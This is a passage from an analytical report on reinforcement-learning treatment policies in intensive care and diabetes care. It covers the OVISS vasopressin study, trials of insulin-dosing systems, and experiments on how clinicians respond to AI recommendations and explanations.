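The OVISS policy came from the records of 3,608 patients already receiving norepinephrine at five California hospitals. Kalimouttou and colleagues split each stay into one-hour steps, beginning an hour after the onset of shock and ending after 120 hours at the latest. At each step the program received the patient's basic characteristics and 14 changing measurements, including the norepinephrine dose, blood pressure, lactate and the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24. Its options were to start vasopressin or continue without it. The policy did not cover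 the dose of vasopressin or when to stop it.

The training method was fitted Q-iteration, which repeats the Q-learning update over a fixed set of records. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critique for intensive-care doctors by Hrishee Vaidya, lists the parts of the reward:

- −20 points for death, in the patient's last hour
- +1 for every hour survived
- +3 for a fall in the SOFA score over the next six hours
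- +1 for a fall in lactate over the next six hours
- +1 for a fall in the norepinephrine dose over the next four hours
- +1 if a mean arterial pressure below 65 rises to at least 65 within four hours

Critics of the AI Clinician had asked for rewards during treatment, which require someone to decide how many points each change is worth. The program gets 24 points for survival when a patient leaves intensive care after 24 hours. It gets the same total when a patient dies after 44 hours, because it gets 44 points for the hours survived and loses 20 for the death. Apart from the discount and the smaller rewards, it was trained to treat these two outcomes as equally good. The Bottom Line calls the values arbitrary and objects that rewarding changes over several future hours counts some benefits twice, since Q-learning already takes the future into account.

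### A second-line drug for almost everyone

Kalimouttou and colleagues then applied the policy to the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals. The table compares the policy's recommendations with what the doctors did.

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time from onset of shock to start | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at start | 0.37 µg/kg/min | 0.20 µg/kg/min |
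| Median SOFA score at start | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate at start | 3.6 mmol/L | 2.5 mmol/L |

The rule departs from doctors' practice more in who gets vasopressin than in when they get it. Coverage of the study emphasised the earlier start, but that difference is only an hour, and in the Boston patients the rule started the drug later, at a median of 5 hours compared with 4 for the doctors. The medians also come from different groups, 3,186 patients for the doctors and 8,884 for the rule. The larger group includes thousands whom doctors managed without vasopressin and who were probably less ill, so some of the difference in norepinephrine dose must come from adding these patients rather than from treating the same patient sooner.

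### What agreement with the rule can show

In the external records, the odds of dying in hospital were lower when treatment matched the rule than when it did not, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81 (95 percent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The odds of needing a kidney machine were also lower, with an odds ratio of 0.47, while the odds of needing a ventilator were the same. To make the two groups comparable, the analysis gave extra weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for someone in their recorded condition. An estimate by importance sampling also favoured the rule.

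These results would show that following the rule saves lives only if the adjustment had removed every other relevant difference between the groups. Doctors tend to keep vasopressin for their sickest patients, and the rule nearly always recommends it, so simple confounding by severity should, if anything, make outcomes look worse when treatment matches the rule. That kind of confounding is therefore probably not the main problem.

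A more likely problem is that early vasopressin may accompany better care in general. Suppose that an attentive team starts vasopressin early and also gets a surgeon to drain the infected abscess the same evening. The patient survives because of the surgery, but in the data the survival looks like an effect of vasopressin. The data did not include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors brought it under control, and Kalimouttou and colleagues list closer monitoring as a possible explanation. Hospital rules can also affect timing. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensive-care specialist Natalie Achamallah points out that some hospitals require a central venous line, which can delay the drug.

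There is also little direct evidence about the rule's timing. The rule recommended vasopressin for 2,362 of the patients who received it, but only 338 of them (14 percent) started it in the hour the rule chose. The analysis counted agreement hour by hour, so a patient's treatment could match the rule for several hours of waiting even if the drug was then started at a quite different time.

The study made three checks for hidden confounding. The first was an E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the whole association. With $RR$ for the risk ratio, inverted if it is below 1, the formula is:

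$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

Because death was common in these patients, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio better than the odds ratio does. The square root of 0.81 is 0.9. Its inverse is 1.11, from which the formula gives 1.46, the figure in the paper. To account for the whole association, a hidden factor would have to be linked to both agreement with the rule and the risk of death by a ratio of at least 1.46 each, beyond everything the analysis adjusted for. The same calculation for the upper confidence limit of 0.91 gives about 1.27, so a weaker factor could make the result statistically insignificant. Prompt surgery for an abscess could plausibly have an effect of that size.

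The second check added characteristics of the hospital and the intensive care unit. In the Pittsburgh data the odds ratio became 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01. The paper calls this consistent with the main result, which is fair for the direction of the effect, but the interval now includes 1, which would mean no effect.

For the third check, the researchers looked for associations that ought not to exist. Agreement with the rule did not predict whether patients died in odd-numbered or even-numbered hours. They also tested a sham policy of starting vasopressin in everyone two hours after the onset of shock, and found no benefit (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). This reassured them that their method does not find benefits everywhere. But if starting earlier saved lives by itself, this policy should have shown a benefit. The result suggests that any real benefit comes from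 choosing when to start for each patient, which is harder to check than a general advantage of starting early.

The association also depended on technical settings. It lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour steps or weighted the parts of the reward equally. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 moved the odds ratio to 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11). These results make it more likely that the original rule's success came partly from a lucky choice of settings, but they don't refute it, because each change produces a different rule.

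### Simple rules and important features

The program would be unnecessary if a single threshold worked as well, so Kalimouttou and colleagues tested three simple rules: start vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min, or when blood pressure is still below 65 at least 12 hours after onset. Treatment that matched any one of these rules was associated with higher odds of death than the doctors' actual practice.

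This was a fairly easy test for the learned rule, because all three alternatives wait until the patient is very ill. The norepinephrine threshold is nearly twice the median dose at which doctors were already starting vasopressin. A rule such as "start at 0.2", which is close to the learned rule's median, would be a fairer comparison, but the paper does not report testing one.

The researchers also used SHAP values, which divide a model's output among its inputs according to how much each contributed. The four most important inputs were the time since the onset of shock, the SOFA score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate. Doctors already watch all four, so the rule does not seem to depend on a strange detail of the records. But the ranking does not show at what values the recommendation changes from "wait" to "start", or how the inputs combine, so a doctor who knows the four inputs still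 cannot work out the recommendation without the program.

### An old argument about early vasopressin

Doctors had argued about early vasopressin for years before OVISS. The VASST trial, published in 2008, randomly assigned 778 patients with septic shock to low-dose vasopressin or more norepinephrine and found no significant difference in deaths. Patients with milder shock seemed to do better on vasopressin, which led to the idea that earlier treatment might work. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite this subgroup in support of their rule, but the test of whether the drug's effect differed with severity gave a P value of 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. VASST was also a poor test of an early start, because patients received vasopressin an average of 11.9 hours after meeting the entry criteria, according to NEJM Clinician.

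The later VANISH trial did not confirm the idea, according to the background section of a trial record on Syfrah, which suggests that broad entry criteria may partly explain this. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), a commentary from the European intensive-care society ESICM, notes that a meta-analysis found no reduction in deaths at 28 days. It also cites a 2023 study of the Boston databases by Xu and colleagues, in which patients who started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose below 0.25 µg/kg/min were less likely to die. That study had therefore reached the main conclusion of OVISS two years earlier, using ordinary statistics.

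Records and trials disagree similarly in *Early Vasopressin Administration in Septic Shock*, which reports on a Korean patient registry and a review of 15 studies. In the registry, patients who started vasopressin 6 to 24 hours after norepinephrine died more often than those who started within two hours. In the review's five randomised trials, early vasopressin did not significantly reduce deaths. The trials may have been too small or enrolled the wrong patients, or the records may share a bias.

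The general direction of the OVISS rule is thus a rediscovery of a disputed idea. Its hour-by-hour advice for individual patients may be new, but nobody has shown that it works.

Specialists drew different conclusions from the study. Mattia Müller and Sascha David, commenting for ESICM, called it "outstanding and well-designed" and took it as support for Xu's finding. Achamallah said it did not show that reinforcement learning makes better decisions than clinicians, but she still concluded that outcomes are better when vasopressin starts earlier and that she should keep following current guidelines. Her conclusion goes further than the evidence. It also makes the rule sound more conventional than it is, because the guidelines reserve vasopressin for patients whose blood pressure remains inadequate, while the rule would give it to 87 percent of patients. Lesnick, a physician who summarises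 research for colleagues, found the study interesting but not a reason to change practice.

The Bottom Line supported a bedside trial with a human checking the decisions, but listed technical problems to deal with first. Fitted Q-iteration can recommend an action that no doctor ever took in a given state, and the researchers did not penalise this. They also capped the largest weights in the mortality analysis without reporting how many they capped.

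A follow-up involving several of the same researchers gives another reason for caution. In *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing with End-to-end Recurrent Q-learning for Dual Vasopressor Control*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained policies that control norepinephrine as well as vasopressin. Clinicians' vasopressin use in the data was 38.8 percent. One policy, which could change norepinephrine by up to 0.1 µg/kg/min per step, used vasopressin 12.4 percent of the time. A near-identical policy that allowed steps of up to 0.2 used it 97.3 percent of the time. The first policy also had a very small penalty on untried actions. Both policies were better than the clinicians by the programs' own estimates, so those estimates clearly can't show whether vasopressin should be rare or routine.

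No trial in which doctors follow the OVISS rule appears to have begun, but several trials are testing when to start vasopressin. The largest, described in BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, has 2,050 participants. It compares a recommendation to start vasopressin when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine with a recommendation to wait for a higher dose. The main outcome is death within 28 days, and data collection for it was planned to finish on 31 July 2026. If the lower threshold saves lives, the rule's general advice to start earlier will be much more credible, but a fixed threshold would then be an obvious alternative to the rule.

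A smaller study at the Cleveland Clinic may matter more for learned rules in the long run. According to FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*, software in the electronic patient record will randomly assign about 300 patients to early or standard timing. A hospital that can test a dose threshold this way could also test a learned policy.

### Insulin and fast feedback

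*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes RL-DITR, an insulin-dosing system built from the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai, covering 119,941 days of treatment. The records divide each day into seven periods, before and after meals and at bedtime, and each glucose measurement produces a reward between −1 and 1. A dangerously low reading, below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L), scores −1. The program therefore learns from several measurements a day of blood glucose, which insulin directly changes.

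RL-DITR has two parts. A "patient model" predicts how glucose will respond to a dose, and a policy practises on this model as it would in a simulator. The simulator is rough. Its predictions for patients outside the training data were wrong by 2.13 mmol/L on average, about a third of the width of the target range of 3.9 to 10.0. Wang and colleagues limited the damage by training the policy to minimise a sum of three terms:

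$$L = L_{RL_1} + \varepsilon_1 L_{RL_2} + \varepsilon_2 L_{SL}$$

The first term favours doses that led to good glucose levels in the real records, and the second does the same for simulated records. The third penalises departures from the dose the doctor gave, which keeps the policy within a range that clinicians would accept and makes a surprising strategy much less likely.

The team tested the system in stages. In one comparison, a panel of three specialists set reference doses for 40 patients. The system's doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones. In a blinded comparison at another hospital, experts preferred the system's plan to the treating doctor's in about 65 percent of cases.

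Then 16 patients received doses from the system for up to five days, and a physician confirmed the doses twice a day. Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and no patient had severe hypoglycemia. However, the trial had no control group, and patients usually improve when they are admitted to get their glucose under control and eat standard hospital meals. When planning the trial, Wang and colleagues had assumed from earlier patients and published work that doctors' own adjustments would lower glucose by the same amount, 2.5 mmol/L, from a starting level of about 11.

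A later randomised trial tested a different system from the same hospital. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control in Patients*, assigned 149 people with type 2 diabetes at three hospitals to insulin doses from a machine-learning system called iNCDSS or from senior endocrinologists. Over five days, glucose was in the target range 76.4 percent of the time with the system and 73.6 percent with the specialists. The difference was 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 8.0. This ruled out a deficit of 6 points, the trial's standard for being no worse than the specialists, but did not show that the system was better. Physicians adopted 98.9 percent of the system's recommendations, so the trial tested it under supervision.

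Fast feedback makes such a trial far smaller than one that counts deaths. For an 80 percent chance of a clear result, the approximate number of patients needed in each of two groups is:

$$n = \frac{7.85\,(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference that matters, and $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the variances of the outcome in the two groups. Ying and colleagues expected a standard deviation of 12 points in each group and wanted to rule out a deficit of 6, which gives 7.85 × 288 / 36, or about 63 patients per group. They aimed for 142 in total to allow for dropouts. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as death, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability. If the OVISS rule would cut deaths from 40 to 35 percent, a trial would need 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2275) / 0.05², or about 1,470 patients per group. That is about 2,900 in total, and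 more if doctors often override the advice.

Errors in insulin dosing are also easier to correct. A doctor who accepts a poor dose in the morning will normally see its effect before the next dose is due, and can adjust that one.

The drawback of this speed is that five days of good readings can show that a system doses competently, but not that it prevents the damage to eyes, kidneys and arteries that high glucose causes over years. Patients care more about that damage than about their glucose this week.

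### Whether the insulin policies were new

*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven randomised trials published between 2020 and 2025. Most were small and short, and the review concludes that the systems can control glucose about as well as conventional care. In one of the larger trials, described in *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes*, either a program or physicians adjusted the insulin doses of 108 young people with type 1 diabetes for six months, and the program controlled glucose no worse than the physicians did.

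*A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* reports a clearer improvement, from a 12-week trial with 84 participants. An app that revised their doses every week lowered HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over about three months, by 0.40 percentage points more than a calculator that never adapted (interval 0.05 to 0.75). However, the trial did not compare the app with a doctor, and good doctors already revise doses in response to recent readings.

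Some learned controllers are designed to copy existing ones. Rodrigues and colleagues describe an artificial pancreas in which a small neural network replaced the usual control algorithm. In retrospective tests, 99 percent of the network's small automatic doses were within about 0.03 units of the original algorithm's. Its advantage was that it needed roughly 300 times less memory, which could help it fit into a wearable device.

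None of these trials appears to have found a way of using insulin that specialists did not already know, and the usual evaluation methods would make one hard to recognise. When Wang and colleagues scored RL-DITR by its distance from the panel's doses, any departure counted as an error, even one that would have controlled the patient's glucose better. Research on reinforcement learning for insulin also still relies heavily on patient records. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* reports higher estimated rewards than clinicians achieved and good ratings from experts, but no patients treated on the model's advice. A short randomised trial would be a better test of whether anything is left to discover if it gave a policy more freedom to depart from doctors' doses, measured the results by patients' glucose, and kept a physician ready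 to intervene.

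## How doctors respond to advice they cannot see into

Physicians in the Shanghai insulin trial adopted almost every dose the system recommended, and the next glucose readings would have exposed a bad dose. A doctor who follows an unusual recommendation for sepsis has no such check, and the AI Clinician's table of estimated values gives no reasons the doctor could examine. How doctors respond to such advice determines whether harmful artefacts or good new strategies reach patients.

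### How far a recommendation moves the dose

Researchers at Imperial College London recruited 86 intensive-care doctors for the experiment in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. Each doctor read the records of 16 patients on a computer, the first four for practice, and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. The screen showed either the record alone or the record with one of three additions: the range of doses that Boston doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommended doses, or those recommended doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare the doses chosen with each addition to those chosen from the record alone.

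| Added information | Average shift in fluid (ml/h) | P value | Average shift in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The AI Clinician's advice changed what doctors prescribed, and the explanation made no noticeable difference. The comparison with colleagues' doses doesn't show that doctors trust a program more than their colleagues, because the program gave a single number while the colleagues' doses appeared as a spread. The two kinds of advice also differed in how far they were from what the doctors would have done anyway.

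The explanation was also poor. The program sorted patients into 750 groups, and the explanation listed the five measurements in which the patient was most typical of their group. This told the doctor why the program had put the patient in that group, but not why a particular dose was best for it. Several doctors commented that the listed measurements made no physiological sense. The result is therefore evidence against this kind of explanation, but weaker evidence about better ones.

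Doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness. Neither these ratings nor the doctors' enthusiasm for AI predicted how closely they followed the explained advice. This is a good reason to distrust questionnaires, which are a common way to evaluate explanations.

Advice also changed how much prescriptions varied between doctors. They became more alike when the recommended dose was lower than doctors' usual choice, and more spread out when it was higher. If the same happened at the bedside, a policy that recommends less fluid and more vasopressor would make fluid doses more uniform and vasopressor doses more varied.

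The experiment measured only how much the AI Clinician's advice influenced doctors. Nobody knows the right dose for these patients, so a shift of 90 ml an hour towards the advice could have been an improvement or a mistake.

### Ignoring, negotiating and trusting

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues studied how clinicians reach such decisions. They rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer records from the Boston hospital and asked 24 intensive-care clinicians from one American hospital system to think aloud while treating four patients. The researchers picked moments when the program's recommendation differed from what most doctors had done. Each clinician treated the first patient without advice, the second with only a recommendation, and the last two with charts. One chart showed which measurements had placed the patient in a state. The other compared five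 possible treatments and showed how often doctors had used each.

Seven of the clinicians ignored the program every time. Two accepted at least part of its advice every time, and three took either all of a recommendation or none of it, depending on how sure they already were. The other twelve negotiated by accepting the fluid but not the vasopressor, changing the amount, or putting off one of the treatments to see whether the other worked.

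Clinicians matched the program's choices for both treatments in about 42 percent of decisions when they saw its advice and 33 percent when they didn't. The charts did not raise this figure, but clinicians rated the program 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when they saw the chart of measurements. Familiarity may explain part of that increase, because the charts always came after the bare recommendation.

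Eight clinicians expected the program, which the researchers had named Sepsis AI, to follow the standard guidelines. Some lost confidence when it instead recommended an early low dose of vasopressor, the most distinctive part of the AI Clinician's policy. One objected that "we never jump straight to vasopressors". Another, told to start the drug in a patient whose blood pressure seemed acceptable, said "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI".

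Some of their other objections were very good. Eleven said they would first gather information at the bedside, for instance by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. The program had no access to such findings, which were also missing from the records it learned from. One clinician compared a recommended 75 ml of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". That odd dose came from how the developers had divided fluid doses into levels, so the clinician had noticed an artefact of the design without knowing how the program worked.

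Several participants said their trust would depend mainly on evidence they had read before using the program, such as a trial in a leading journal. Sivaraman and colleagues see a circular problem, because clinicians want a successful trial before they follow the advice, but a trial can succeed only if clinicians follow it.

If doctors don't always follow a rule, a trial may need many more patients to detect its benefit. In the vasopressin example from the previous section, a trial of a rule that cuts deaths from 40 to 35 percent needs about 1,470 patients per group if doctors always follow it. If they follow it half the time and the benefit falls in proportion, to 2.5 percentage points, the same formula gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2344) / 0.025², or about 5,960 patients per group, four times as many. A trial of the originally planned size would probably miss the benefit.

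The study shows some ways of responding, but 24 people and four patients are too few to establish how common each is among doctors in general. It also didn't measure whether ignoring the program was wise. The seven who ignored it may have been right, given the problems with the evidence for the AI Clinician.

### Stopping an unsafe dose

The Imperial team then moved from computer screens to a simulated intensive care ward with a mannequin, working monitors, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 physicians to treat six patients each. They chose doses for each patient, saw a recommendation, and could then change the doses. They also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. Four of the six recommendations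 were safe and two were unsafe.

Physicians stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives the first figure as 92 percent, but that includes cases in which the physician asked for a senior opinion without stopping the dose. Junior physicians asked for help much more often than senior ones. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse tried three times to change the physician's mind. Only two physicians, both junior, gave in and let an unsafe dose through.

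These numbers are reassuring about gross errors, although 17 percent of the unsafe doses would still have gone ahead without a second opinion. Unsafe advice also somewhat influenced the physicians' own prescriptions. After seeing it, they changed their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min. The influence of safe and unsafe recommendations did not differ significantly on a scale from ignoring the advice to adopting it completely.

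The researchers wrote all of this advice themselves, rather than taking it from a program. They defined "unsafe" as an extreme overdose or underdose, such as a sharp increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves and high blood pressure. The study therefore shows that physicians usually reject a large departure from normal practice, but not that they can tell a good new strategy from a bad one, because every large departure was bad by design.

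Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations far outside usual practice, of which 80 are mistakes and 20 are real improvements. If doctors stop 83 percent of recommendations that extreme, they block about 66 of the mistakes and 17 of the improvements. Patients are much safer than if the system acted alone, but because the doctors block good and bad recommendations at the same rate, improvements still make up only one in five of those that get through.

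A useful system would sometimes be right when it contradicted its users, and they would need a way to tell those cases from its errors. Festor and colleagues call this a "mysterious oracle dilemma". Explanations are supposed to help, and in this study the screen showed four kinds: how much better the program rated its dose than the alternatives, the predicted change in the risk of death, the most important measurements, and the most influential past cases.

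Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the physicians looked. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, counted an average of 962 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the increase was on the recommendation. The explanations received an average of 94 fixations each for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, a difference the study was too small to confirm or rule out. Festor and colleagues report that physicians also did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice. They seem to have recognised an extreme dose on sight, without needing to find out where the program had gone wrong. A subtle error would not stand out as a tenfold overdose does.

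### Correcting weak advice

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, a more recent experiment by Sivaraman and other colleagues, comes closer to testing judgement. In late 2025, they gave 228 American critical-care physicians up to six difficult cases each. The advice came from a working system that finds the 100 most similar past cases and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment for each case in advance, without seeing the system's advice, and the researchers called the top-rated ones optimal.

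Physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1 percent of the time without advice and 56.3 percent of the time with a single recommended treatment, even though always following the recommendation would have been optimal only 31.8 percent of the time. They often responded to a poor recommendation by choosing a plan one step away from it, such as the same fluid with a different vasopressor decision. These neighbouring plans were optimal far more often than more distant ones. Seven participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

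The gain over physicians without advice was not statistically significant after the researchers allowed for multiple comparisons. The evidence is stronger that these physicians could use weak advice without making worse decisions. They also had information the system lacked, because the researchers had added findings from physical examinations and scans to the case descriptions.

Less prescriptive advice worked no better than a single recommendation, although the researchers had expected it to help physicians think independently. Physicians who saw two or three options to consider chose an optimal treatment 47.9 percent of the time. Those who saw only options to avoid did so 42.9 percent of the time, significantly less often than those who saw a single recommendation.

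The experiment is a biased test of how physicians treat a new strategy. It defined "optimal" as what five experienced specialists preferred, so a physician who moved a better treatment back towards convention would have appeared to improve it. Scoring an insulin system by how far its doses are from a panel's has the same bias.

### Whether explanations improve judgement

Diagnosis is easier to study, because researchers can establish what was wrong with the patient and count the mistakes. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states to judge whether patients' breathing failure came from pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians saw some cases without help, some with predictions from an ordinary model, and some with predictions from deliberately biased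 models. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also received explanations of the predictions.

In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a biased model that rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. Its explanations were heat maps that marked the parts of the chest X-ray it relied on. These highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, so the evidence of the fault was visible to anyone who could recognise it.

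Clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time without help. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them. Heat maps may therefore offset some of the harm from biased models, though the difference of 2.3 points had a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Even with heat maps, clinicians using the biased models did clearly worse than with no model.

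Other studies of explanations for AI medical advice have had mixed results. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies, 13 of which measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. In three studies, explanations made wrong advice more harmful by persuading clinicians to accept it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they saw a program's predictions. Adding a visual explanation raised it to 88.5 percent, a gain too small to be significant.

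Explanations can also improve how people use advice on average without helping them catch errors. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the rate at which people relied on advice appropriately by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 percent with one, so the gain did not come from catching errors. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly concludes from clinical research that explanations change how much weight clinicians give to advice without necessarily helping them tell whether it is correct.

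Some kinds of explanation seem to help. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate when the explanation pointed to features of the patient's own image than when it compared the image with typical examples. The user's experience also matters. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* summarises dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues in which experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people did. But doctors may be poor judges outside their specialty. The Imperial researchers cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10 percent rejected wrong advice about a skin problem.

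A newer study shows that trying to make explanations convincing can reduce their value as a check on the advice. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, built explanations for a neural network that recommends insulin doses. They used medical knowledge to constrain the explanation method and revised it until three specialists agreed that its output made medical sense. With the explained advice, junior clinicians chose doses more accurately and senior clinicians changed little, but both groups felt more confident.

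The revisions changed the explanations but not the network that chooses the dose. If that network used a strange pattern in the records, or had found something new, a method built to produce medically sensible reasons could conceal that. Such explanations may be good for teaching junior doctors accepted practice, but that is a different purpose from showing why a program departed from it.

### Tested accuracy or a model people can read

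The philosopher Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), argues that medicine already accepts treatments it can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. They had a convincing rationale for using drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, but trial results published in 1989 showed that the drugs increased deaths. London would therefore ask for rigorous evidence that an opaque system is accurate in a specific use, and would restrict it to that use.

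One objection is that a drug is the same substance in every hospital, whereas a learned policy's advice varies by patient and depends on how the hospital records its data. A trial of the whole policy is therefore weak evidence for an unusual dose given to one patient. London's best reply is that drug trials have the same limit, since an average benefit does not guarantee a benefit for the next patient, and that the remedy is more testing and continued monitoring. His position does not support the sepsis policies, however, because none of them has passed the kind of test he asks for.

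Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) makes the opposite demand in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, where she wants developers to build models that people can read. She argues that when the inputs are meaningful measurements, a model simple enough to read is often as accurate as an opaque one. She also objects to explaining an opaque model afterwards. An explanation that matched the model in every case could replace the model. One that matches it in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

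*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a program trained on pneumonia patients that learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Hospitals had sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. Using this pattern to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous. The researchers found the problem because one of their models consisted of rules they could read, and they suspected that a more accurate neural network had learned the same pattern.

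Rudin's position could rule out the strategies that people need a machine to find. For example, nobody has written a short list of rules that plays Go as well as AlphaGo. Readers may also reject a sound rule because it contradicts what they believe. Her best answer is that a readable rule can still be surprising, and its readers can then investigate why. Developers should at least have to show that a simple model does worse before they use an opaque one. The OVISS study of vasopressin did not fully meet that standard, because its three simple rules all delayed the drug until patients were very ill.

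Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, share Rudin's distrust of explanations added afterwards but favour London's remedy. They argue that a heat map may show which part of a lung influenced a model's output but not which feature there mattered, so the doctor assumes it was whatever a doctor would look for. They accept that explanations can help developers find faults across many cases, but for decisions about individual patients they would rely on thorough validation.

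At least for heat maps, the trial by Jabbour and colleagues supports Ghassemi's side on the charge that explanations give doctors false assurance when the model is wrong. Defenders of explanations can reply that heat maps are a crude early method, and that the radiologists in Prinster's study benefited from a better one. This is a fair answer to any claim that explanations are useless, but it does not address false assurance.

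The disagreement between London and Rudin is smaller in practice than it sounds, because reading a model and testing it reveal different things. Reading the pneumonia rules exposed a fault before any patient was at risk, but it could not have shown that the corrected rules would save lives. There would be a stronger case for using an opaque policy that had succeeded in a trial than a readable one that had never been through a trial.

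### The European duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively in use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. The article does not require a model whose inner workings people can follow, or any particular kind of explanation.

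The duty does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already need safety approval under other European laws. These products include medical devices, and so most software that recommends drug doses.

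A hospital can easily give doctors a stop button, and the physicians in the simulated ward mostly used theirs when a dose was extreme. It will be harder to show that doctors can oversee a system whose errors look reasonable. The clinicians who saw the biased X-ray models were free to disregard them, but their diagnoses still got worse.

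## New drugs and biological mechanisms that a laboratory can check

A program that picks out a promising molecule can be just as opaque as one that recommends drug doses. But a laboratory can test the molecule without knowing why the program chose it, as it can with AlphaFold's protein shapes. A microbiologist adds the molecule to a dish of bacteria and checks the next day whether they have grown. A second team can repeat the test. Sepsis researchers, by contrast, can still judge their treatment policies only from records.

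Like a strategy, a molecule or a hypothesis about how bacteria exchange genes can be an artefact, a rediscovery or something new, although it isn't strictly a strategy because it doesn't tell anyone what to do in each situation. Laboratory tests are good at exposing artefacts, but they can't show whether someone else had the idea first, a question that has caused two public disputes since 2025.

### How a neural network picked halicin

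Jonathan Stokes and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported the antibiotic halicin in the journal *Cell* in 2020. They measured how 2,335 molecules affected the growth of the gut bacterium *E. coli* and trained a neural network on the results, according to the review *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatrics*. About 120 of the molecules, or 5 percent, stopped the bacteria from growing.

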